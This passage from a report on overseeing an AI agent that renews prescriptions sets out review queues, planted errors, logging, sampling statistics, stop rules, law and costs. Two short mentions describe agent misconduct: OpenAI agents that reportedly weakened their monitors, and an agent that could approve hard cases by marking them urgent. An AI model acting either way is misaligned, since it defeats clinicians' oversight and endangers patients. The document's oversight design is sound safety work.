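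Doctronic proposes to update its clinical guidelines regularly and to use patients' outcomes in training the AI. Oskowitz's plan to make the system less cautious would also change it. Yet the review stages are based on numbers of patients or prescriptions, with no separate count of cases handled since the last update. A drug group could complete its 250 reviewed prescriptions with one version of the AI and move to the next stage with another. The state's slides do list checks for "model drift" (changes in how a model performs over time) among the tasks of long-term oversight.

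A company can guard against this by keeping the cases that doctors have already reviewed and running each new version on them before release. If the new version renews apixaban for a patient whom the old one referred to a doctor, somebody should find out why. The old cases won't reveal errors in situations they don't include, so if decisions in a drug group have changed, it also makes sense to return to reviewing that group's prescriptions before they go out, at least for a while.

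## A worked example of overseeing an agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a large clinic uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 renewal requests a day, five days a week. Like Doctronic's system in Utah, the agent either renews a prescription or refers the request to a doctor. The clinic has to decide which renewals a doctor sees first, what to record, and when to stop the agent.

The Utah pilot and the experiments on people who check AI are directly relevant to these decisions. The studies of drug cabinets and barcode scanners support the decisions only by analogy, because those machines follow fixed rules. The clinic's workload figures are assumptions, which a real clinic would replace with its own.

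### Sorting the requests

If the agent refers the same share of cases to doctors as Doctronic's did in its first five months, doctors will receive 280 of the 1,000 requests, and the agent will propose to renew the other 720. Suppose 120 of these need a doctor's approval before they go to the pharmacy, because a mistake with the drug could cause serious harm, as with the blood thinner apixaban, or because the patient is overdue for a blood test or has a new illness. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic limits how many refills a patient can get without seeing a clinician, and the clinic could copy that rule.

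The argument for reviewing every high-risk renewal is based on an analogy with the US pharmacy study, in which all the potentially life-threatening target errors came from a process that scanned only one dose per batch.

The clinic should decide drug by drug which ones are high-risk, because a class can be too broad. In the Doctronic agreement, the cardiovascular class contains both statins and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

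The other 600 renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review a random 50 of them the same day, when there may still be time to stop a wrong one. Nolla's acne pilot also uses daily reviews in its second stage, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The clinic adds ten planted errors a day to test the doctors. At five minutes a case, the work comes to about 38 hours a day:

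| Cases for doctors | Per day | Doctor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent refers | 280 | 23.3 |
| High-risk renewals, before issue | 120 | 10.0 |
| Random sample of other renewals, after issue | 50 | 4.2 |
| Planted errors | 10 | 0.8 |
| Total | 460 | 38.3 |

### What to log and what to divide by

For each request, the log should record the patient's name, the drug and dose, the records the agent consulted, the patient's answers, the decision, the model version, and who reviewed the case and when. Each prescription must be traceable to one patient's request, unlike many of the high-risk items that VA staff removed under generic entries. The VA case is only an analogy, but there is direct evidence that the agent should not control the log, because OpenAI's own agents have weakened the systems that monitored them.

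| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | Requests the agent passes to a doctor | All requests |
| Rejection rate | Agent-approved renewals that a doctor rejects | Agent-approved renewals that a doctor reviewed |
| Bypass rate | Renewals sent without a required review | Renewals that required one |
| Catch rate | Planted errors that doctors reject | Planted errors that doctors saw |
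| Run-out rate | Patients who run out of tablets while waiting | All requests |

The clinic should calculate the rejection rate separately for high-risk renewals and for the random sample, because only the sample represents the 600 renewals that no doctor sees beforehand.

As with cabinet overrides, dividing the bypasses by all 1,000 requests would make the problem look much smaller than it is. The clinic should also compare its log with the pharmacies' lists of prescriptions received, because a renewal that bypassed the review may also be missing from the log.

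A falling rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the doctors are checking less carefully, and the planted errors help to show which. Suppose doctors used to reject 5 per cent of renewals and catch 80 per cent of planted errors, and now reject 2 per cent and catch 32 per cent. If they reject only renewals that are wrong, the agent's error rate was 6.25 per cent in both periods (5 ÷ 0.80 and 2 ÷ 0.32), and the rejection rate fell because the doctors caught fewer of the errors.

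The measures include the run-out rate because a clinic could improve most of its other figures by having the agent refer nearly every request, which would leave patients waiting.

### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose doctors review 100 randomly chosen renewals and find nothing wrong. If 3 per cent of all renewals were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

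| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if none is wrong | Chance of seeing an error if 0.5% are wrong | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 22% | 1 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 39% | 2 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 71% | 5 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 92% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 60 |

One day without errors in the sample is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If 0.5 per cent of renewals are wrong, a daily sample of 50 will contain no errors on nearly four days out of five. Even 250 cases without an error, the number reviewed in Utah's first stage, would be compatible with one wrong renewal in 85.

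These figures assume that the sample is random, which rules out taking the first 50 renewals of the morning, and that errors are independent of each other. If an update makes the agent misread every blood pressure prescription on Thursday, nobody could predict it from the clean samples taken from Monday to Wednesday.

The upper bound also holds only if the reviewers spot every error, which is the least realistic assumption. In the experiment with faulty prescribing alerts, students caught only 22 per cent of the dangerous drugs that the system had missed. Dividing the bound by the measured catch rate gives a rough correction. If the clinic's doctors did no better than the students, the bound after 500 apparently clean cases would be 2.7 per cent instead of 0.6.

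An upper bound is also not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend including what is already known. In Utah, neither doctor agreed with about 3 per cent of the AI's recommended renewals. If the clinic gives that result the weight of 100 earlier cases, three of them wrong, and then sees 100 clean ones, its estimated error rate becomes three in 200, or 1.5 per cent. The choice of weight is a matter of judgement, but ignoring the Utah result would be a mistake.

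Sampling measures the error rate but prevents few errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, three of the 600 routine renewals are wrong each day, and the sample includes one of them about every four days. Missing the others is tolerable only for drugs where a wrong renewal seldom does much harm before somebody can correct it.

Results for each drug class also take much longer to collect. If the clinic divides its 50 daily cases equally among eight classes, it will need 16 weeks to review 500 cases in each.

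### Who checks, and how to check the checkers

Doctors with the authority to refuse a renewal should do the reviews, and their pay should not depend on how many they approve. Five minutes per review, or 12 reviews an hour, is a guess. The junior pharmacists in Shanghai took 2.33 minutes per prescription without AI, but reviewing a renewal also involves reading the patient's answers and history. Ten doctors could cover the work in four one-hour sessions each. Short sessions seem prudent because the experiments on checking AI didn't cover full shifts.

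The doctor's screen should show the original bottle photo, pharmacy record and test results next to the agent's summary. The experiments suggest that people catch more errors when the comparison is easy.

The clinic could put all 460 cases into one queue that hides the agent's recommendation until the doctor has decided. The evidence on deciding first is mixed, so the clinic should also try showing the recommendation from the start and compare catch rates. A shared queue would probably also help doctors stay attentive, because most of the agent's referrals will probably involve a real difficulty and doctors won't spend whole sessions looking at only correct renewals, though this is only an inference.

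A nurse should phone the patients in five of the 50 sampled cases each day and ask the questions again, because the doctors can't see what the agent failed to ask.

The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated dose or an interaction with a new painkiller, and the software must block every planted prescription, even if a doctor approves it. One planted case per doctor per day produces 100 results in two weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Collecting 100 results for a single doctor would take 100 working days, so the clinic shouldn't judge anyone on a bad week.

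### Urgent requests

A patient who runs out of apixaban on a Friday afternoon may be in more danger from a delay than from the renewal. The clinic needs an equivalent of the cabinet override, with somebody reviewing each use afterwards. An urgent request goes to the top of the duty doctor's queue, with a target of 15 minutes. If a record is unavailable, the doctor can authorise a few days' supply where the law allows it, and the full review follows the next working day.

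Several rules for the urgent route come by analogy from hospitals. The doctor has to enter a reason, and "urgent" shouldn't be the first item on the menu, which is where one VA hospital had "Floor Stock". If another doctor has put a renewal on hold, the urgent route must not release it until the two have spoken, because in one reported case a nurse used an override to give an opioid that a pharmacist had questioned.

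The agent can mark a request as urgent but should not have permission to approve it by this route. Otherwise, an agent under pressure to finish its work could approve difficult cases by labeling them urgent.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

The clinic should stop the agent from renewing a drug on its own as soon as one of its renewals may have caused serious harm. For less serious errors, it needs a threshold. If it is willing to accept an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it could stop automatic renewals when doctors find five or more errors in a weekly sample of 250. At that error rate, this would happen by chance about once in two years. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, the clinic would have an 87 per cent chance of stopping the agent in the first week. But if the rate only doubled to 1 per cent, the chance would be 11 per cent a week, so the clinic should also look at the trend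 over several months.

The agent should also stop if it can't reach the prescription records, instead of relying on the bottle photo. To detect a connection that works but supplies old data, the clinic could each morning run 20 test requests with known answers, including one for an invented patient whose dose changed the day before.

With the agent off, a day's 1,000 requests would take 83 doctor hours at the same five minutes each. Doctors who normally handle 460 cases would fall behind by 540 a day, leaving 1,620 patients waiting after three days. The clinic should ask patients to request renewals two weeks before their tablets run out, deal first with those who have the fewest left, and arrange in advance for extra doctors. The plan should cover several weeks, since Ascension's outage lasted five.

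A half-day drill every three months would show whether the doctors can open the records they need without the agent. They would still be deciding hundreds of cases a day, so the drill would mainly test logins, staffing and phone numbers rather than skill.

After a model update, the clinic reruns saved cases. If the agent's decisions on a drug have changed, that drug goes back to full review before issue. The clinic could require 250 clean cases before letting the agent renew it alone again. Reviewing them would take about 21 doctor hours, spread over about four months for a drug with three renewals a day, and would leave an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the error rate.

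### What the law and professional guidance require

Under this design, 550 prescriptions a day reach patients without a doctor seeing them, and most US clinics probably couldn't do that legally. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's tool is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

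A state's permission may also be short-lived. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and either party can end it at any time for any reason. So a clinic in the same position would need its manual route even if the software never failed. The agreement also requires monthly reports on how many requests were accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. The clinic's log could supply all of these figures.

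The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the relevant rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that those products include medical devices. A renewal agent would probably count as a medical device, in which case the rules would apply to it from August 2028.

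The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The clinic's design would meet these requirements. The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a weak protection, because the students who followed faulty alerts had been told that the alerts could be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so the clinic's use of planted errors goes beyond its requirements.

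The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the clinic itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to suspend the system if it may present a risk, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

US professional guidance is less specific. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued guidance with seven elements of responsible AI use, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025). *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, says the guidance is voluntary and covers governance, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that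 it calls for ongoing monitoring but gives few details of how to do it.

Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks and that the Joint Commission has launched a certification. The certification is for hospitals and health systems, so an independent clinic might not qualify. It usefully recognises organisations that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring, but an organisation can have all three and still not know what share of the agent's errors its doctors catch.

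### Whether the checking cancels the savings

If a doctor needs five minutes for a renewal without the agent, 1,000 renewals take 83 hours, and the design saves 45 of them. But Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If they spend only two minutes on each, the clinic needs 33 hours without the agent and 38 with it. The clinic would also have to pay for the software, the nurse's calls and somebody to write the planted cases. The agent saves time only if a renewal without it takes more than about 2.3 minutes.

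Patients' fees may not cover the difference. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in Utah and said the fee paid for checking identities and retrieving records. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the clinic's 38 hours cost $5.75 per request.

But 23 of the 38 hours are spent on requests that the agent refers, and many of those patients would need a doctor's attention anyway. Checking the agent's own decisions takes the other 15 hours, or $2.25 per request. Removing the random sample would save only four hours, and the clinic would lose its main evidence on 600 renewals a day. The sample also doesn't have to grow with the number of renewals. If the clinic needs only one overall error rate, 50 random cases a day give about as good an estimate for 6,000 renewals as for 600.

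The larger savings would come from moving high-risk drugs out of full review and reducing unnecessary referrals, and both require evidence that only checking can provide. If the agent still costs more than it saves after these changes, the clinic could use it only to collect information for the doctor. A clinic can't count on savings that come from not looking for mistakes, because it may pay for those mistakes later in hospital admissions and lawsuits.

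This reply is weaker where doctors are scarce. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient in one of those areas may have to choose between an AI renewal with little checking and no renewal. The lightly checked renewal is probably better for a statin, but with apixaban both a wrong renewal and a missed one can be dangerous. A clinic with few doctors should therefore spend their time on apixaban renewals first.
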